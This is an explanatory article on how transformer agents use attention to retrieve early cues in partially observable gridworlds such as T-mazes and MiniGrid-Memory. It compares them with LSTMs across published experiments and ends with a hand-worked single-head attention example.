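# How transformer agents use attention to recall earlier observations in partially observable gridworlds

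## The tasks, the agents and the attention operation

A transformer agent is a program that chooses its actions with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. Researchers often study small transformer agents in gridworlds, which are mazes of square cells that an agent moves through one step at a time. In many gridworlds, the agent sees only nearby cells, and something it saw early in an episode (one run through the maze) determines what it should do much later. A transformer can handle this because its central operation, attention, lets it use earlier observations when it chooses an action.

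In mazes this small, the experimenter knows which observation mattered, when the agent saw it and which action depended on it, and can check whether the network used it. These mazes also separate recalling an early observation from learning which early action led to a late reward, two abilities that ordinary tasks mix together.

### Partially observable tasks

In reinforcement learning an agent learns from rewards. At each time step t it receives an observation oₜ, takes an action aₜ and receives a reward rₜ. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, write the history up to step t as

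hₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

and let both the reward and the next observation depend on all of it. A policy, π(aₜ | hₜ), gives the probability of each action after a given history. The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode, often with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1.

A task is partially observable when the current observation does not contain everything needed to choose the best action. This usually happens because different states of the environment produce the same observation, so an agent cannot tell which state it is in from that observation alone (Esslinger, Platt and Amato, 2022, *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*).

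Take a corridor of five cells. In the first cell a sign shows "north" or "south", each in half of the episodes. The next three cells look alike, and the fifth is a fork that looks the same every time. The agent succeeds if it turns the way the sign pointed. A policy that sees only the present observation receives identical input at the fork in both kinds of episode, so it must turn north with the same probability p in both. Its chance of success is

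½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½

whatever p is. Training cannot improve on this, as long as nothing in the view at the fork gives the sign away. A policy that also has access to the first observation can succeed every time. The sign is the cue, and the fork, where the agent must act on it, is the junction. The stretch of past observations and actions that the transformer can attend to when it acts is its context.

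### T-mazes

The T-maze came to machine learning from work on animals. *Concomitant activation of D1 dopamine and α2A adrenergic receptors improves cognition* (2026) describes one form of the rodent test, in which a gate blocks one arm of the T and the rat enters the other. The experimenter puts the rat back in the start box for five seconds and then opens both arms. The rat earns food only by choosing the arm it has not yet visited, and nothing in the maze then marks which arm that is.

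Ni and colleagues trace the task's roots in neuroscience to O'Keefe and Dostrovsky's *The hippocampus as a spatial map* (1971), but the connection is fairly loose. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky recorded from the hippocampus of rats on a small raised platform, not in a T-maze, and reported that eight of 76 units responded only or most strongly when the rat was in a particular place and facing a particular way. Later research with mazes took from that work an interest in memory for places.

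Bakker (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory*, introduced the version of the T-maze still used to test learning agents. The agent can move north, east, south or west, and each observation has three digits. The observation at the start is 011 or 110, which Bakker calls a "road sign". It is 101 in every corridor cell and 010 at the junction. The reward is 4 for a correct turn at the junction and −0.1 for a wrong turn or for standing still in the corridor. Bakker varied the corridor length from 5 to 70 cells, and in a noisy variant replaced the outer digits of the corridor observation with random numbers between 0 and 1.

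Bakker made the corridor easy to walk so that a failure would indicate a problem with memory rather than steering. Learning is still difficult because an untrained agent wanders, so the gap between seeing the sign and reaching the junction is longer than necessary and varies between episodes. The episodes become regular enough to make the link between sign and turn clear only after the agent has learned to walk straight to the junction.

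Two T-Maze variants by Ni and colleagues matter for much of the later evidence. In the Passive T-Maze, the agent starts on the cell that shows the cue. In the Active T-Maze, that cell is one step to the left of the start, away from the junction, and the agent has to go there to read the cue. Both mazes give a reward of 1 for reaching the correct goal and a small penalty whenever the agent falls behind the pace of the best route. The passive agent therefore only has to remember the cue, while the active agent must also learn to step left first, even though the benefit appears only at the far end of the corridor.

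### MiniGrid-Memory

MiniGrid is a collection of simple gridworlds for reinforcement learning. Its memory task, which the Farama Foundation's *Memory* page documents, starts the agent in a small room containing an object. A narrow hallway leads from the room to a split, with an object at each end of it, and one of the two matches the object in the room. The agent has to walk to the match. It can turn left, turn right or step forward; four further actions are of no use here. Success pays

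1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed)

and failure pays nothing. The episode ends when the agent reaches either object or runs out of time.

How much memory this takes depends on how far the agent can see. By default it sees a 7 × 7 square of cells. Bloom and Bailey (2023), in *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, used a small map on which that view includes both the object beside the agent and the two at the split from the first step. The best route is four steps forward and a turn, and by then the first object is out of sight. Bloom and Bailey describe the choice as an "exclusive or". Let A stand for whether the first object is a key or a ball, and B for which way round the two far objects lie. With suitable labels, the agent should turn left when exactly one of A and B is true. Neither fact alone favours either side, so the agent has to combine the remembered object with the arrangement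 at the split.

Other researchers narrow the view to 3 × 3 cells and lengthen the corridor. *Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory* (2023) describes a 41 × 41 map on which the agent starts at a random point in the corridor and must first go to the room to identify the object. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) uses a 17 × 17 map, also with a 3 × 3 view. A version in which the agent must first find the cue resembles the Active T-Maze and tests more than recall.

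### Key-to-Door

Key-to-Door has three rooms, which the agent passes through in a fixed order. The first contains a key. The second contains apples, each of which gives an immediate reward. The third contains a door that gives a reward only if the agent picked up the key. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) treats the apple room as a distractor because its rewards obscure the connection between the key and the door.

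The name covers several different tasks. *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment* (2021) allots 15 steps to the key room, 90 to the apple room and 15 to the door room, places between 1 and 20 apples, and gives a reward of 10 for the door. The agent sees the whole map and a flag for whether it holds the key, so this version is fully observable, unlike the original. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) keeps a partial view and adds a variant with ten apples that are randomly either all worth 1 or all worth 10, so an agent that eats them all collects 10 or 100 and the door adds little to the total. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) leave the middle room empty and give a reward of one or zero at the door.

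As Ni and colleagues point out, a good policy for Key-to-Door needs little memory. The agent should go to the key if it sees a key and to the door if it sees a door, regardless of what happened before. Learning to pick up the key is the hard part, because the reward for doing so comes a whole room later.

### Tokens, attention and the residual stream

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, each a vector, or list of numbers. Esslinger and colleagues turn each observation into one token. They use a learned matrix to convert the observation into a vector of the right length, then add a learned vector that marks its position in the sequence. Bloom and Bailey's network learns a separate vector of 256 numbers for each feature at each position, such as "key at column 2, row 6" or "green at column 2, row 6", and sums the vectors for whatever is in view to form the observation token. The query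 token is the token for the present moment, from which the network predicts the next action.

The tokens pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a small feedforward network, which works on every token separately. The attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel, each with matrices of its own. From the vector at token i a head computes three new vectors: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. (This "key" has nothing to do with the keys that lie about in the mazes.) The head then compares the query of token i with the key of every token j up to and including i, and turns the results into attention weights:

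wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) ÷ Σₘ≤ᵢ exp(qᵢ · kₘ)

Here qᵢ · kⱼ is the dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. This function, the softmax, makes every weight positive and makes the weights of each token sum to 1. The head's output at token i is the weighted sum of the values:

zᵢ = Σⱼ≤ᵢ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

Chen and colleagues give the operation in this form. Most implementations also divide the dot products by the square root of the vectors' dimension to keep the products from growing too large.

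Suppose the context holds four tokens: the cue, two corridor cells and the junction, which is the query token. If their dot products with the junction's query are 3, 0, 0 and 0, the exponentials are about 20.1, 1, 1 and 1. The cue then receives a weight of 0.87 and each of the others 0.04, so the head writes mostly the cue's value vector into the junction token. If this changes the action, the agent has performed retrieval. The weights measure how much of each value vector enters the mixture, but not what those vectors contain or how they affect the choice.

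The restriction to j ≤ i is the causal mask, which stops a token from attending to later tokens. It lets a network learn from every step of a recorded sequence in one pass, without the observation at step 10 affecting the prediction for step 3.

The output of a head does not replace the vector at the token. The network adds it on. In the notation of Parisotto, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning*, a layer takes the vectors E from the layer below and computes

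Y = E + Attention(E), and then E′ = Y + Feedforward(Y)

with a rescaling step, layer normalisation, left out here. The running vector at each token, to which every layer adds its output, is the residual stream. The placing of the normalisation decides how literally one can take this picture. The original transformer rescales the sum after each addition, so the stream changes in ways other than by adding. Parisotto and colleagues move the rescaling to the input of each part, and an observation's first vector can then travel from the bottom of the network to the top unaltered beneath whatever the layers add to it.

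Heads in the second layer read streams that the first layer has already modified, so the cue can reach the junction by more than one route. A corridor token may copy the cue in layer one, and the junction token may then copy it from the corridor token in layer two. An agent can therefore reach further back than the context of a single layer. Parisotto and colleagues use 12 layers, each with a memory of 512 steps, and give the upper limit of the network's reach as 12 × 512 = 6,144 steps.

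### The contrast with recurrent networks

Before transformers, most agents with a memory used a recurrent network, usually a long short-term memory network (LSTM). A recurrent network processes one observation at a time and updates a fixed-size state at every step. In an LSTM, as Bakker describes it, each memory cell holds a number that does not decay by itself. An input gate controls what enters the cell, an output gate controls when its content reaches the rest of the network, and a forget gate clears the cell. Bakker's T-maze agent had three memory cells. It had to store the road sign in them at the first step, keep it through a corridor of uninformative observations and release it at the junction.

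In a transformer, the cue's token stays in the context, so the network does not have to identify it as important when it first appears. The network selects it at the junction, where attention must favor the cue's token over all the others. But the context is finite, so the transformer loses a cue once it is too old for any chain of layers to reach, whereas an LSTM can in principle retain it indefinitely.

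Which design does better in practice depends on the task and on how training goes. Ni and colleagues found that transformers could recall a cue over much longer corridors than LSTMs. But *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a perfect success rate for an LSTM agent on the classic single-corridor T-maze, and notes that transformer agents tend to be unstable when rewards are sparse. Parisotto and colleagues had already found that the standard transformer, trained by reinforcement learning, often did no better than random play.

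### Learning online from rewards

An agent that learns online plays the game, collects its own episodes and adjusts itself according to the rewards. Most methods for this rely on temporal-difference (TD) learning. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the return still to come from each state s, and after every step moves it towards the reward it received plus its estimate for the next state:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α (rₜ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ))

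where α sets the size of the adjustment. Consider three cells in a row with a reward of 1 on leaving the last, all estimates starting at 0, and α and γ both equal to 1. If the agent updates each cell as it leaves it, the first episode raises only the estimate for the third cell. The second episode raises the second cell's, and the third episode the first cell's. News of a reward thus travels backwards one step at a time, which makes long delays costly.

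Q-learning applies the same idea to pairs of states and actions. It moves Q(s, a) towards the reward plus the highest Q-value available in the next state, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest value. In a partially observable task, the agent has to use the history in place of the state. The Deep Transformer Q-Network of Esslinger and colleagues passes the last k observations through a transformer, which outputs a set of Q-values at every token. The agent chooses its action using only the Q-values at the query token, but training uses all of them, including those at the start of the window, where the network has almost no context.

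Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another common method, adjusts the policy directly. It makes an action more likely when the outcome was better than the value estimate, and limits how much the policy can change in one update. Parisotto and colleagues trained their agent with V-MPO, a related method that also learns from fresh episodes and limits each update.

Their network, the Gated Transformer-XL (GTrXL), appears throughout work on memory in reinforcement learning. Besides where it places the normalisation, it differs from a standard transformer in two ways. The first is a cache, inherited from the language model Transformer-XL, which stores each layer's vectors for past steps so that later tokens can attend to them. During training, the network treats the cached vectors as constants. If the cue is already in the cache when the agent reaches the junction, the gradient from an error there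 can change how the heads read the stored cue, but it cannot flow back into the computation that encoded the cue.

GTrXL also puts gates where the plain additions were. In the best-performing version the new stream is

(1 − z) × x + z × h

where x is the old stream, h is a candidate that the gate computes from the old stream and the layer's output, and z is a learned number between 0 and 1 for each position in the vector. Parisotto and colleagues start training with z close to 0, so that the layers initially do almost nothing and the agent acts on its current observation alone. Their reasoning is that an agent often has to learn simple reactions before its memory is of any use, much as Bakker's had to learn to walk down the corridor first.

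### Learning from recorded episodes

A Decision Transformer does not learn from rewards by trial and error. Chen and colleagues train it to predict the actions in a fixed set of recorded episodes, in the way a language model learns to predict words. Every time step supplies three tokens: the return-to-go, the observation and the action. The return-to-go is the reward still to come in that episode,

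R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

which is known because the episode is over. From the observation token at step t, and everything before it, the network predicts the action aₜ. When the trained agent plays, the experimenter fills in the first return-to-go by hand, say 1 for success, and after each step subtracts whatever reward has arrived. The agent then produces the sort of actions that preceded such a return in the recordings. No TD updates take place, and news of the reward does not have to travel backwards step by step, since each training example already contains the outcome.

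What such an agent can learn depends on the policy that generated its recordings. For Key-to-Door, Chen and colleagues used episodes of random actions, in which only the return-to-go distinguishes the occasional success from the failures. Bloom and Bailey used recordings of a policy that already solved MiniGrid-Memory. *Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory* used 10,000 episodes from a PPO-trained agent that itself had a Transformer-XL. When the recorded policy is competent, its turn at the junction already depends on the cue, and the new network only has to copy that dependence. The new network's inner workings are good evidence of how a transformer stores and retrieves a cue, but much weaker evidence that an agent could have discovered from rewards alone that the cue mattered.

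### Learning to act from a supplied record

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. The network learns to predict the best action in a given state from a record of another agent's experience in an unfamiliar task. The experimenter, who knows each training task completely, supplies the correct actions. The network's weights are then frozen, so it can learn about new tasks only from the record in its context.

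*From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) applies this method to 5 × 5 gridworlds with a hidden reward and to tree-shaped mazes. The record is a list of transitions, each giving a state, an action, the next state and the reward. A vector of ten random numbers represents each place, and the test mazes use vectors that did not appear in training, so the network cannot have memorised where the reward is. The agent's current place does not reveal the reward's location either. The record provides this information, as the road sign does in a T-maze, but it may be spread over many transitions.

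Lee and colleagues put the query state at the front of the sequence, while Fang and Rajan put it at the end. With the query last, the causal mask keeps the record's tokens from attending to it, so the network computes their representations without access to the state it has to act from.

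## How far back a task makes an agent remember

A cue is useful only if the agent can still recall it at the junction, so the number of steps between the cue and the junction matters. That number is hard to define because a reward, an observation, an action and a value can each depend on a different stretch of the past, so Ni and colleagues define four memory lengths, one for each.

### Four memory lengths and a bound

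Each memory length is the smallest n for which the last n steps, including the current one, do as well as the whole history hₜ, at every step and after every possible history.

- The reward memory length, m_reward, concerns the expected reward: E[rₜ | last n steps, aₜ] = E[rₜ | hₜ, aₜ].
- The transition memory length, m_transit, concerns the next observation. Given the last n steps and the action aₜ, anything older adds no information about oₜ₊₁.
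- The policy memory length, l_mem(π), concerns the agent's own choice. Given the last n steps, the action of policy π does not depend on anything older.
- The value memory length, l_value(π), concerns the return still to come under π: Q(last n steps, aₜ) = Q(hₜ, aₜ).

In a version of the earlier five-cell corridor where the agent can only step forward until it reaches the fork, the reward for a turn at step 5 depends on the sign at step 1, so the reward memory length is 5. The transition memory length is only 3, because the fork must come next after three corridor cells in a row but may not after two. The best policy's choice of turn and the values of the two turns also depend on the sign, so the policy and value memory lengths are both 5.

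Ni and colleagues prove that

l_mem(π\*) ≤ l_value(π\*) ≤ max(m_reward, m_transit)

where π\* is an optimal policy that uses as little memory as any optimal policy can. The bound is useful because an experimenter usually knows the rules of a maze but may not know its best policy.

The left-hand inequality holds because an agent can choose well from the action values alone. If the last n steps determine those values, a policy that uses only those steps and takes the most valuable action does at least as well as π\*. The optimal policy with the least memory therefore needs at most n steps.

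The right-hand inequality limits the value length to at most m, the larger of the reward and transition lengths. An action's value is a sum of expected future rewards, so it depends on how rewards arise, how observations follow one another and what the agent will do later. The rules for rewards and observations involve at most m steps. The agent's later choices begin at step t + 1. If its policy looks back k steps, one of them is step t + 1 itself, so at most k − 1 are in the history up to t. The value length is therefore at most the larger of m and k − 1. By the left-hand inequality, k is at most the value length. If k − 1 were larger than m, k would have to be at most k − 1, which is impossible, so the value length is at most m.

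The two sides can be far apart in both inequalities. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent in a T-maze with a three-cell corridor that keeps only two observations, the cue and the current one. It cannot tell how far along the corridor it is, so its value estimate in every corridor cell is the average (γ + γ² + γ³) ÷ 3. With γ = 0.9 that is 0.81, while the correct value in the first cell is 0.73. The agent still acts correctly because the right action in all three cells is to step forward, so it needs less memory to act well than to predict the return.

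Repeat First, a card task that Ni and colleagues analyse, shows the opposite gap, where the reward depends on older observations than the agent needs to remember. The agent earns a reward whenever its action repeats the first card it saw, which may be 831 steps back. Once it has answered correctly, it can copy its last answer, so two steps of memory are enough to act well.

### Long episodes without long memories

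The length of an episode can be a misleading guide to how far back an agent must remember. In MiniGrid-Memory, an episode on the 17 × 17 map may last 1,445 steps, but the best policy never needs to look back more than 51. In the worst case, that policy walks the corridor in both directions and then goes along the side passage, which Ni and colleagues put at no more than three times the side length of the map.

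The reward memory length of the same task can be the full 1,445 because it covers every possible history, including one in which the agent sees the object and then wanders for over a thousand steps before choosing. The theorem is correct here, but its figure is 28 times too large.

Those wandering histories still matter during training, because an untrained agent produces them. Nangue Tasse and colleagues note that no finite window is long enough for every policy in the Active T-Maze, since a poor policy can stay in one cell indefinitely. A context long enough for a trained agent may therefore be too short to still include the cue in many of the episodes the agent has to learn from.

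An agent's context length limits its memory length, because its policy cannot depend on steps it does not receive. A longer context does not make the policy use the additional steps, but a context that is too short causes abrupt failure. In an experiment in *Decision Titan* (2026), the cue was six steps back, but the context held only five. A plain Decision Transformer failed, while a version with an additional memory solved the maze.

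Memory length also does not measure how much an agent must remember. In the Passive T-Maze, the required window grows with the corridor, but only the cue and the junction matter. Nangue Tasse and colleagues use this by letting the agent choose which stored observation to discard when a new one arrives. They trained agents on a maze of length 16, tested them at length one million, and report that two stored observations were enough regardless of length. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out the number of bits an agent must store and the effect of noise.

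### The correlation horizon

Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, measure the distance for each cue separately. If an informative event begins at step t_e and lasts Δt further steps, and the agent must act on it at step t_r, the correlation horizon is

ξ = t_r − t_e − Δt + 1

A cue visible for a single step has Δt = 0, so the horizon in the five-cell corridor is 5 − 1 − 0 + 1 = 5, the same as the memory length. A task with several cues, or with corridors of varying length, has a set of horizons, but its memory length describes only the worst case.

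Cherepanov and colleagues compare each horizon ξ with the agent's context length K. When ξ ≤ K, the cue is still in the context, and the agent needs only what they call short-term memory. When ξ > K, the agent must carry the cue beyond its context, which they call long-term memory. Under this definition, a transformer that recalls a cue from 1,500 steps ago uses short-term memory if its context holds 1,500 steps. The terms are a little unfortunate, but the comparison is the right one. To test for memory beyond the context, an experimenter has to make K smaller than the shortest horizon in the task.

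In an experiment with MiniGrid-Memory, researchers trained two agents, one with a context of 22 steps and the other with 14. Both used a GPT-2-style transformer, a small network of the kind used for language models, and were trained with soft actor-critic, a method that rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. Both agents did well when the corridor length varied, so that horizons ranged from 7 to 22, but the agent with the shorter context failed when every corridor had a horizon of 22.

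The first test made the agent seem to remember more than it did. If all horizons from 7 to 22 were equally common, a context of 14 would contain the cue in half of the episodes, and the agent would win half of the rest by guessing, for a success rate of 75%. An agent can therefore have a fairly high average over corridors of mixed lengths while guessing on all the long ones.

### The Passive T-Maze result of 2023

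Ni and colleagues designed the Passive T-Maze so that all the memory lengths equal the episode length, T. They compared a GPT-2-style transformer with an LSTM at lengths from 50 to 1,500, running each ten times from different random starting weights. Both networks received the whole episode as context. Previous tests of transformer agents had used tasks that needed contexts of 50 to 831 steps.

They trained both with double deep Q-learning, a form of Q-learning in which one network picks the next action and a slowly updated copy estimates its value. The agent stores past steps in a large buffer and learns from them repeatedly. During training it sometimes acts at random in order to explore, and in this maze that is a delicate matter. The episode lasts exactly as long as the best route, so one wasted step means that the agent can no longer reach the goal in time, and it pays a penalty of 1/(T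 − 1) on every later step in the corridor. Ni and colleagues therefore lowered the rate of random actions to 1/T. An episode then contains no random action with probability

(1 − 1/T)ᵀ ≈ 0.37

however long the corridor is. At a fixed rate of one in a hundred, hardly any episode of 1,500 steps would have reached the goal.

The transformer solved the maze at every length up to 1,500. The LSTM began to struggle at a length of 250, where its return fell below the 0.5 that a memoryless policy earns by guessing at the junction. It must therefore have had some trouble walking the corridor too, so its low scores are not due to forgetting alone.

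The best transformer in this experiment had one layer and one attention head. A single layer cannot relay the cue through intermediate corridor tokens, so the junction token must have retrieved it directly from the first step, up to 1,499 steps earlier. Training was slow despite this simple form of retrieval, because the computation grows with the square of the context length. At 1,500 steps, a training run took about six days on one A100 processor, compared with four for the LSTM.

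### A harder version with images

The same transformer design did much worse on Passive Visual Match. In this task, the agent moves through a 7 × 11 grid and sees the 5 × 5 patch around it as an image. It first sees a random colour, then enters a phase where it can collect apples for immediate rewards, and finally has to pick the square of that colour out of three. A policy without memory succeeds a third of the time.

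With memory lengths above 120, the transformer agents succeeded slightly more often than the LSTM agents, but both stayed close to one third. The transformer agents earned far higher returns, mostly because they collected more apples. (About 30% of the LSTM runs at length 1,000 broke down numerically, and the plots omit them.)

Ni and colleagues attribute the low success to the apples. A longer middle phase contains more of them, so the bonus for the correct colour is a smaller part of the total reward and the agent has less incentive to learn what the colour is for. This is plausible, but the experiment also differs from the T-Maze in other ways. The agent had to learn to read images, and Ni and colleagues trained it with a version of soft actor-critic, which had done worse than double deep Q-learning in their preliminary T-Maze runs. The result does show that a context covering the whole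 episode does not ensure that an agent will use the cue inside it.

### Later tests of recall

Cherepanov and colleagues repeated the T-Maze comparison with a Decision Transformer and an LSTM. They trained both on recordings from corridors of a set length and tested them on shorter and longer ones. Both did well after training on lengths up to 150. At a training length of 300, the Decision Transformer succeeded every time and the LSTM 87% of the time. At 600 and 900, the LSTM's success rate collapsed, while the transformer's stayed high.

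This agrees with the 2023 result even though the agents learned in a different way. The transformer was easier to train on long corridors, but the LSTM did better when tested on corridors longer than those used in training. The Decision Transformer failed once the cue lay outside its context. The LSTM's memory had no fixed limit, and an LSTM that had trained successfully on short corridors could retain the cue well beyond the lengths it had practised.

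Cherepanov and colleagues found the same limit in two online transformer agents trained by Q-learning, one of them the Deep Transformer Q-Network. Both performed well in the Passive T-Maze as long as the correlation horizon fit within the context, but their performance dropped sharply when it did not.

### Retaining a cue and rewriting it

In all these mazes the agent sees one cue, which stays valid. Retention means keeping such a cue available until the agent needs it, while rewriting means replacing a cue that no longer applies with a newer one. An agent may be good at retention but bad at rewriting, for example if it keeps following the first sign it saw.

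When a new cue replaces an old one, an LSTM can use its forget gate to discard the old one. In a transformer, the old cues stay in the context, so attention has to pick out the newest. This is harder than finding a single cue, because an old "left" sign and a new one look identical. Suppose the context contains the signs left, left and right, in that order, and a head gives all three the same weight. Its output is then two thirds "left", and the agent turns the wrong way. To pick out the newest sign, the head needs information about when each sign appeared as well as what it showed.

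Oleg Shchendrigin and colleagues tested this ability in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*. Their Endless T-Maze is a chain of corridors. At the start of each corridor, the agent sees a new left or right cue for one step, and only that cue determines the correct turn at the next junction. The observation also contains the agent's position in the corridor. The reward is +1 for a correct turn and -1 for a wrong one. Corridors all have the same length in the fixed condition and random lengths up to a maximum in the varied condition.

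More corridors make the episode longer without adding to the memory length. Ten corridors of length 10 take over a hundred steps, but the agent never needs to look back much further than ten steps. The extra corridors do add outdated cues and more chances to make a mistake.

The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent completed the whole chain. All agents trained with PPO for two million steps. The guessing column gives the expected share for an agent that reaches every junction but ignores the cues, which is one half raised to the number of corridors.

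| Corridor length | Corridors | Guessing | LSTM, fixed | GTrXL, fixed | LSTM, varied | GTrXL, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
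| 10 | 5 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The LSTM solved nearly every task. GTrXL stayed close to guessing on almost all of them, even with a single corridor of five cells, where there is no earlier cue to replace. The large exception was its success rate of 0.61 on ten fixed corridors of length 5. Guessing would complete such a chain about once in a thousand episodes, and reaching 0.61 requires getting roughly 95% of the individual turns right, so at least some of those runs must have learned to follow the newest cue.

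Shchendrigin and colleagues state that each success rate is an average over ten training runs, reported with its standard error. For the LSTM's average of 0.69, the printed error is 0.31. Ten success rates between 0 and 1 with that average cannot have a standard error above about 0.15, so either the average covers fewer runs or the printed error is not a standard error. This hardly affects the LSTM's many perfect scores, but it makes the intermediate results, including GTrXL's 0.61, harder to interpret.

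To find out what made the LSTM successful, Shchendrigin and colleagues replaced it with simpler recurrent networks. A network without gates succeeded in only some of the mazes. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), which has two gates to the LSTM's three, did better, but adapted less well than the LSTM to corridor lengths it had not trained on. They conclude that rewriting probably depends on a learned way of forgetting.

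The agents ranked differently on the other task, Color-Cubes, in which an agent must reach a cube of a given colour on a grid. The Trivial version has one cube and one target. GTrXL succeeded every time, the LSTM 52% of the time, and a network without memory never. The Medium and Extreme versions have three cubes, and those that are not the current target may jump to new places while the agent is moving. In the Extreme version, the agent learns the new positions but not which colour has moved. Every agent scored zero on both versions, so they were too hard to reveal any difference between the memories.

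### Why the two studies seem to disagree

One transformer recalled a cue from 1,500 steps earlier, while another, GTrXL, could not recall one from about five steps earlier in the Endless T-Maze. The distance to the cue cannot explain this, because GTrXL had a memory of 100 past steps, many times the length of a single corridor.

The architecture is probably not the cause either. GTrXL has four layers here, with eight heads in each, and it encodes how far apart two steps are, which is more than the one-layer network of 2023 had. It also solved Trivial Color-Cubes and, in some runs, a chain of ten corridors, so a network of this design can evidently learn to remember an observation and act on it. Its size may have been a disadvantage, since Ni and colleagues found that their smallest transformer did best in the Passive T-Maze.

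Shchendrigin and colleagues suspect that sparse rewards are the cause. They point out that the agent did well in Color-Cubes, where it receives a small penalty whenever it moves away from the target. The Passive T-Maze also corrects the agent at every step. The Endless T-Maze gives weaker guidance, and the description of it is inconsistent. In the main text, the agent receives a penalty of 0.01 for failing to move forward, but in the appendix it receives the same penalty for forward steps too.

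This can only be part of the answer. In a five-cell corridor, an agent soon reaches the junction by chance, and the reward of 1 or −1 immediately follows its turn. The agent completed half of its episodes, so it had plenty of these rewards to learn from, but it still failed to connect the turn with the cue.

Results in *Memory Gym* (Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues, 2023) suggest that the strength of the training signal matters more generally. In the Mortar Mayhem task, an agent on a small grid sees ten movement commands and then has to carry them out in order. A Transformer-XL trained with PPO completed between 1.3 and 5 of the ten. With the same memory and reinforcement learning algorithm, it completed all ten when it was also trained to reconstruct what it saw.

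In an endless version, where the list grows by one command at a time, a GRU reached an average of 115 commands at its best and the Transformer-XL about 16. The transformer's layers together could reach back 766 steps, which was longer than its episodes, and enlarging the network did not close the gap. Also training it to predict the next target position raised its score to 36, and further adjustments raised it to 47, still far below the GRU. So the network could remember more than it learned to from rewards alone.

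The learning algorithm and its settings differ even more between the two T-maze studies. Q-learning with a buffer lets an agent learn many times from the same successful episode. Ni and colleagues made one update for every four steps of play, which comes to millions of updates at length 1,500. PPO uses each batch of episodes briefly and then discards it. The settings that Shchendrigin and colleagues list imply about 2,900 updates for GTrXL in its two million steps and about 39,000 for the LSTM. The LSTM also had a much larger bonus for varied actions, which stayed at 0.1, while GTrXL's fell from 0.001 to a millionth. With a small bonus, an agent can more easily settle on always turning the same way before it learns what the cue is for.

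Neither setting can be decisive by itself. Shchendrigin and colleagues also tested Fast and Forgetful Memory, an agent whose stored traces fade with time. It solved both single fixed corridors every time with the same small starting bonus and even fewer updates, about 1,500. But a four-layer transformer may well need more practice than a smaller and simpler memory. The settings differ because they tuned each agent separately for each environment, so the table compares whole training set-ups. Training one transformer with both algorithms on the same short maze would settle the matter, but neither study includes that experiment.

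The 2023 experiment supports the fairly narrow claim that a small transformer can learn from rewards to recall a simple cue from 1,500 steps back, provided that its context holds the whole episode, the rewards keep it walking in the right direction and it trains for a long time. The Passive Visual Match result is a reason not to extend this claim to tasks with images and distracting rewards, and the experiment did not involve outdated cues.

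The Endless T-Maze experiment gives good evidence that an LSTM trained with PPO can replace old cues with new ones, even when the corridors vary in length. It also shows that GTrXL can fail on a very short maze with a tuned training set-up. It gives much less evidence about whether transformers can replace old cues, because an agent that cannot use the only cue in a single corridor will also fail with three, whether or not it can tell a new cue from an old one.

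## How an attention head fetches a cue

A single attention head can retrieve a cue from the start of a maze when the agent reaches the junction, and the arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand. The example here is an invented agent with one layer and one head, like the transformer that performed best in Ni and colleagues' Passive T-Maze experiments, but with no feedforward network and only four numbers in each token.

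### A worked example

The maze is the five-cell corridor with a sign at the start and a junction at the end. The four numbers in a token encode whether the cell holds a sign, which way the sign points, whether the cell is part of the corridor, and whether it is the junction.

| Token | Sign | Direction | Corridor | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue "left" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cue "right" | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
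| Corridor cell | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Junction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At the junction, the context holds five tokens. The key matrix W_K picks out each token's first number, so the cue's key is 1 and every other key is 0. The query matrix W_Q picks out the junction's last number and multiplies it by 6, so the junction's query is 6. Each token's score is the junction's query times that token's key, which is 6 for the cue and 0 for the three corridor tokens and the junction itself. Since e⁶ is about 403, the softmax gives the cue a weight of 403 ÷ 407 = 0.99.

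The value matrix W_V picks out the second number, so the cue's value is 1 for "left" and −1 for "right", and all the other values are 0. After a left sign, the weighted sum of the values is 0.99. A fourth matrix, the output matrix W_O, determines where in the residual stream this number is added. Here it is added to the direction entry, so the junction's token changes from (0, 0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.99, 0, 1) and now contains the direction given by a sign that is out of sight.

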